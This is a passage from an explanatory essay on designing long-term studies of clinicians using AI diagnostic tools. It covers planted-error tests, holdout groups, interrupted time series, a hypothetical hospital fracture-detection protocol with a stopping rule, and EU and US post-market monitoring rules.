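The catch rate for planted items rose over the four years, the opposite of vigilance decline. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a small share of them each year. The tests may also have kept screeners alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that planted items make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. If a hospital plants errors during a study and then stops, its staff may check less carefully afterwards. The hospital can measure this effect by leaving a random half of the staff out of the tests until the final months.

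In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) planted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without in the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and none reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read the same mammograms in a laboratory session where half the images showed cancer, and they missed only 12%. The difference is probably mainly due to how rare cancer is in normal screening, although the radiologists also knew the second reading was an experiment. Either way, a laboratory test would have made routine screening look much safer than it was.

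A test of how people check AI should include both false marks and missing ones. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, argue that clinicians may treat the absence of an AI alert as a sign that the patient is fine. They offer no data, but a test that included only false marks could not show whether they are right.

### Registries and time series

Planted errors measure carelessness, not injuries to patients. For injuries, researchers need a *registry*, a database that records the same information about every patient for years. An *interrupted time series* compares what happens after a tool's introduction with the trend before it. The simplest model is

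Y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + k·(t − t₀)·D(t)

Y(t) is the outcome in month t, the tool arrives in month t₀, and D(t) is 0 before that and 1 afterwards. b is the trend before the tool arrives, c is the immediate jump when it does, and k is the change in the trend. A harm that grows with use would mostly affect k.

For example, a hospital's missed fractures might fall from 7.2 to 6.0 per 1,000 X-rays in the year before it introduces an AI, and then to 5.4 in the year after. The earlier trend would have brought the rate down to 4.8. If that trend would have continued without the AI, the AI has added 0.6 missed fractures per 1,000 X-rays, even though the rate fell.

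Registry studies are cheap and cover everyone, so they don't rely on volunteers and have the best chance of revealing rare harms. US researchers used cancer registries this way, though with a different analysis, to check whether computer-aided detection helped in routine mammography. The weakness of these studies is that the tool isn't assigned at random, so a new scanner or a change in how doctors record injuries could shift the trend in either direction. Comparing the trend with data from similar hospitals that don't use the AI helps to rule this out. The registry also needs to record which version each doctor used and when that doctor started, or researchers can't separate drift from changes in users.

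### Which design detects which threat?

| Threat | Design | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Long-lasting holdout | The tool's effect in its first months and in its second year |
| Observation | Logs or planted errors that continue after the study | The same people during and after the study |
| Selection | Rollout in random order to all staff | People who would have volunteered and everyone else |
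| Vigilance decline | Planted errors | Catch rates of new and experienced users on the same date |
| Deskilling | Withdrawal test with a holdout | Unaided results of long-term users and people who never had the tool |
| Drift | Regular tests of the AI alone on recent cases | The AI's accuracy by date and version |
| Rare harm | Registry with an interrupted time series | The harm rate and its earlier trend, across all patients |

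### A two-year protocol for a hospital

In a hypothetical example of how the designs fit together, a hospital group wants to introduce an AI that marks possible fractures on X-rays. It randomly assigns its 120 doctors, who each read 2,000 X-rays a year, to four equal groups, spreading each department's doctors evenly across them.

| Group | Doctors | AI starts | Exposure at the end of month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
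| A | 30 | Month 4 | 21 months |
| B | 30 | Month 10 | 15 months |
| C | 30 | Month 16 | 9 months |
| D (holdout) | 30 | After the study | None |

Nobody uses the AI in the first three months, which provide a baseline. In months 16 to 18, group A is in its second year of use, group B is in its third quarter and group C is just starting. All three use the same version of the software, so differences between them reflect experience, as in Google's method.

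Planted errors make up 1% of the X-rays that AI users see. Each is an archived image with an invented patient and a wrong AI output. Half have a false mark, and half show a fracture that the AI has left unmarked. Each doctor gets about five per quarter, or 150 per group. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in a group's catch rate from 90% to 78%, but not to judge individual doctors. Buser and colleagues found that distinguishing individual screeners with reasonable reliability took about 100 tests each, which would take five years at this rate.

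In months 3, 12 and 24, every doctor has a withdrawal week, working without AI. If one X-ray in ten shows a fracture, each group will see about 120 fractures that week, which is only enough to detect a drop of about 15 percentage points from a detection rate of 85%. Each doctor therefore also reads 60 archived X-rays, half of them with fractures. This adds 900 readings of fractures per group, so the study can detect a drop of about five points, though the drop would have to be somewhat larger if doctors vary a lot. A decline only on the ordinary X-rays suggests that doctors are making less effort, while a decline on both sets suggests that they have lost skill.

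To detect drift, staff run the AI by itself each month on a sample of recent X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The hospital also links every X-ray to the patient's later records to find injuries that doctors missed. By the end of the study, AI users will have read about 225,000 X-rays, which by the rule of three gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 75,000 X-rays.

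*Stopping rule.* Suppose unaided doctors make six serious errors per 1,000 X-rays, while the AI makes 20. If doctors using the AI go wrong only by missing its errors, they need to catch 70% of them to do as well as before (20 × 0.3 = 6). The hospital measures the catch rate with planted errors, which may be easier to catch than real ones, so it sets the minimum at 75%. It suspends the AI if any group's catch rate is below that for two quarters in a row. A group with a true rate of 70% has about an 83% chance of triggering a suspension in any given pair of quarters, while a group with a true rate of 85% will almost never trigger one. An independent committee also reviews serious injuries every quarter and can suspend the AI at once.

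The protocol has no equally quick way to end the study for early success. If the hospital gives group D the AI in month 12 because detection has risen, it loses the group it needs to measure how much unaided skill has declined by month 24. The extra reading for a doctor in group A is about 35 planted X-rays and 180 archived ones, around 5% of two years' work.

### Objections

Withholding a useful tool may harm patients. This objection is serious when good evidence already shows that the tool helps them, but weaker when the evidence comes from a short pilot, because nobody yet knows whether the people in the holdout are losing anything. Computer-aided detection spread to most US mammography before large studies found no clear benefit, and a holdout might have revealed this years earlier. If a hospital can train only 30 doctors at a time, choosing them at random doesn't increase the average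 wait. If the tool clearly saves lives, the hospital should give up the holdout and the withdrawal weeks, but it can still plant errors and test unaided skill on archived cases.

People in the control group may also use AI on their own. If 40% of them use a chatbot that weakens skills as much as the hospital's tool does, the study will measure a ten-point loss of skill as six points. The analyst can correct this by dividing by 0.6, but only if the hospital knows how many people use other AI and how it affects them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring compliance and randomising whole teams where colleagues influence one another. The problem is manageable for a fracture detector built into X-ray software, but researchers studying a general writing assistant may soon be unable to find a group that doesn't use AI. They could then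 only compare different tools or amounts of use.

A hospital should never plant errors in the AI's output for a patient awaiting a diagnosis, because they could endanger the patient. Evans and colleagues instead used old images with fictitious names and identification numbers, and blocked the cases from official interpretation. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the researchers revealed that the case was a test. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and the hospital's ethics board had approved the study.

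Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no planted item. People can also score well on planted items by rejecting nearly everything, so a hospital should count how often doctors overrule the AI when it is right.

The AI model will probably be out of date before a two-year study ends. The trial guidelines recommend keeping the same version throughout, but that could produce precise results about software people no longer want. It is better to use *rolling cohorts*. Every six months, a new randomly chosen group starts with the current version, and earlier groups upgrade to it too. If one cohort has 12 months' experience and catches 75% of planted errors, while another has just started and catches 84%, the nine-point gap is due to their different histories, even if the software has changed twice. Some of the gap might come from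 bad habits people learned while using an early version, and comparing several cohorts would help to show this.

Human habits may also last longer than any version of the software. Mackworth's results on attention are still useful although nobody uses the radar that prompted them. The speed at which people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right could be similarly stable, but nobody has measured it across several generations of AI. A large improvement in accuracy could change people's habits, as the experiment with recruiters suggested. Lengthy studies also burden participants, and Long and colleagues list how to balance that burden against frequent check-ins as an unsolved design problem. Planted errors and automatic logs help reduce the burden because they require no questionnaires.

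### What do regulators require after release?

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, this duty has applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. However, the monitoring is meant to check whether systems still meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI, which take effect later. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The monitoring duty will therefore have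 little practical force for most medical AI before August 2028.

Even then, a type of system already on the market will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption makes some sense for software faults, but users can become careless or lose skills even when the software stays the same. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

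The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report some malfunctions, and the agency can order follow-up studies of certain devices. Some decision-support software doesn't legally count as a medical device, so these requirements don't cover it.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal slow changes in users, because they depend on somebody connecting an injury with the AI. Karraz and Shahin argue that if an AI fails to flag a problem and the doctor, relying on the AI, misses it too, the record will show only that the doctor missed it. A gradual fall in the share of problems caught would look like a series of unrelated human mistakes.

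The European duty is broader. The Act requires human oversight and mentions automation bias, so a supplier could reasonably collect data on how many errors users catch. But Article 72 covers the AI system's performance and doesn't explicitly require measuring users' vigilance or unaided skill. A supplier could probably comply by tracking the software's accuracy and users' complaints. Hospitals that want to know whether their doctors' vigilance or unaided skill is changing will mostly have to test this themselves.
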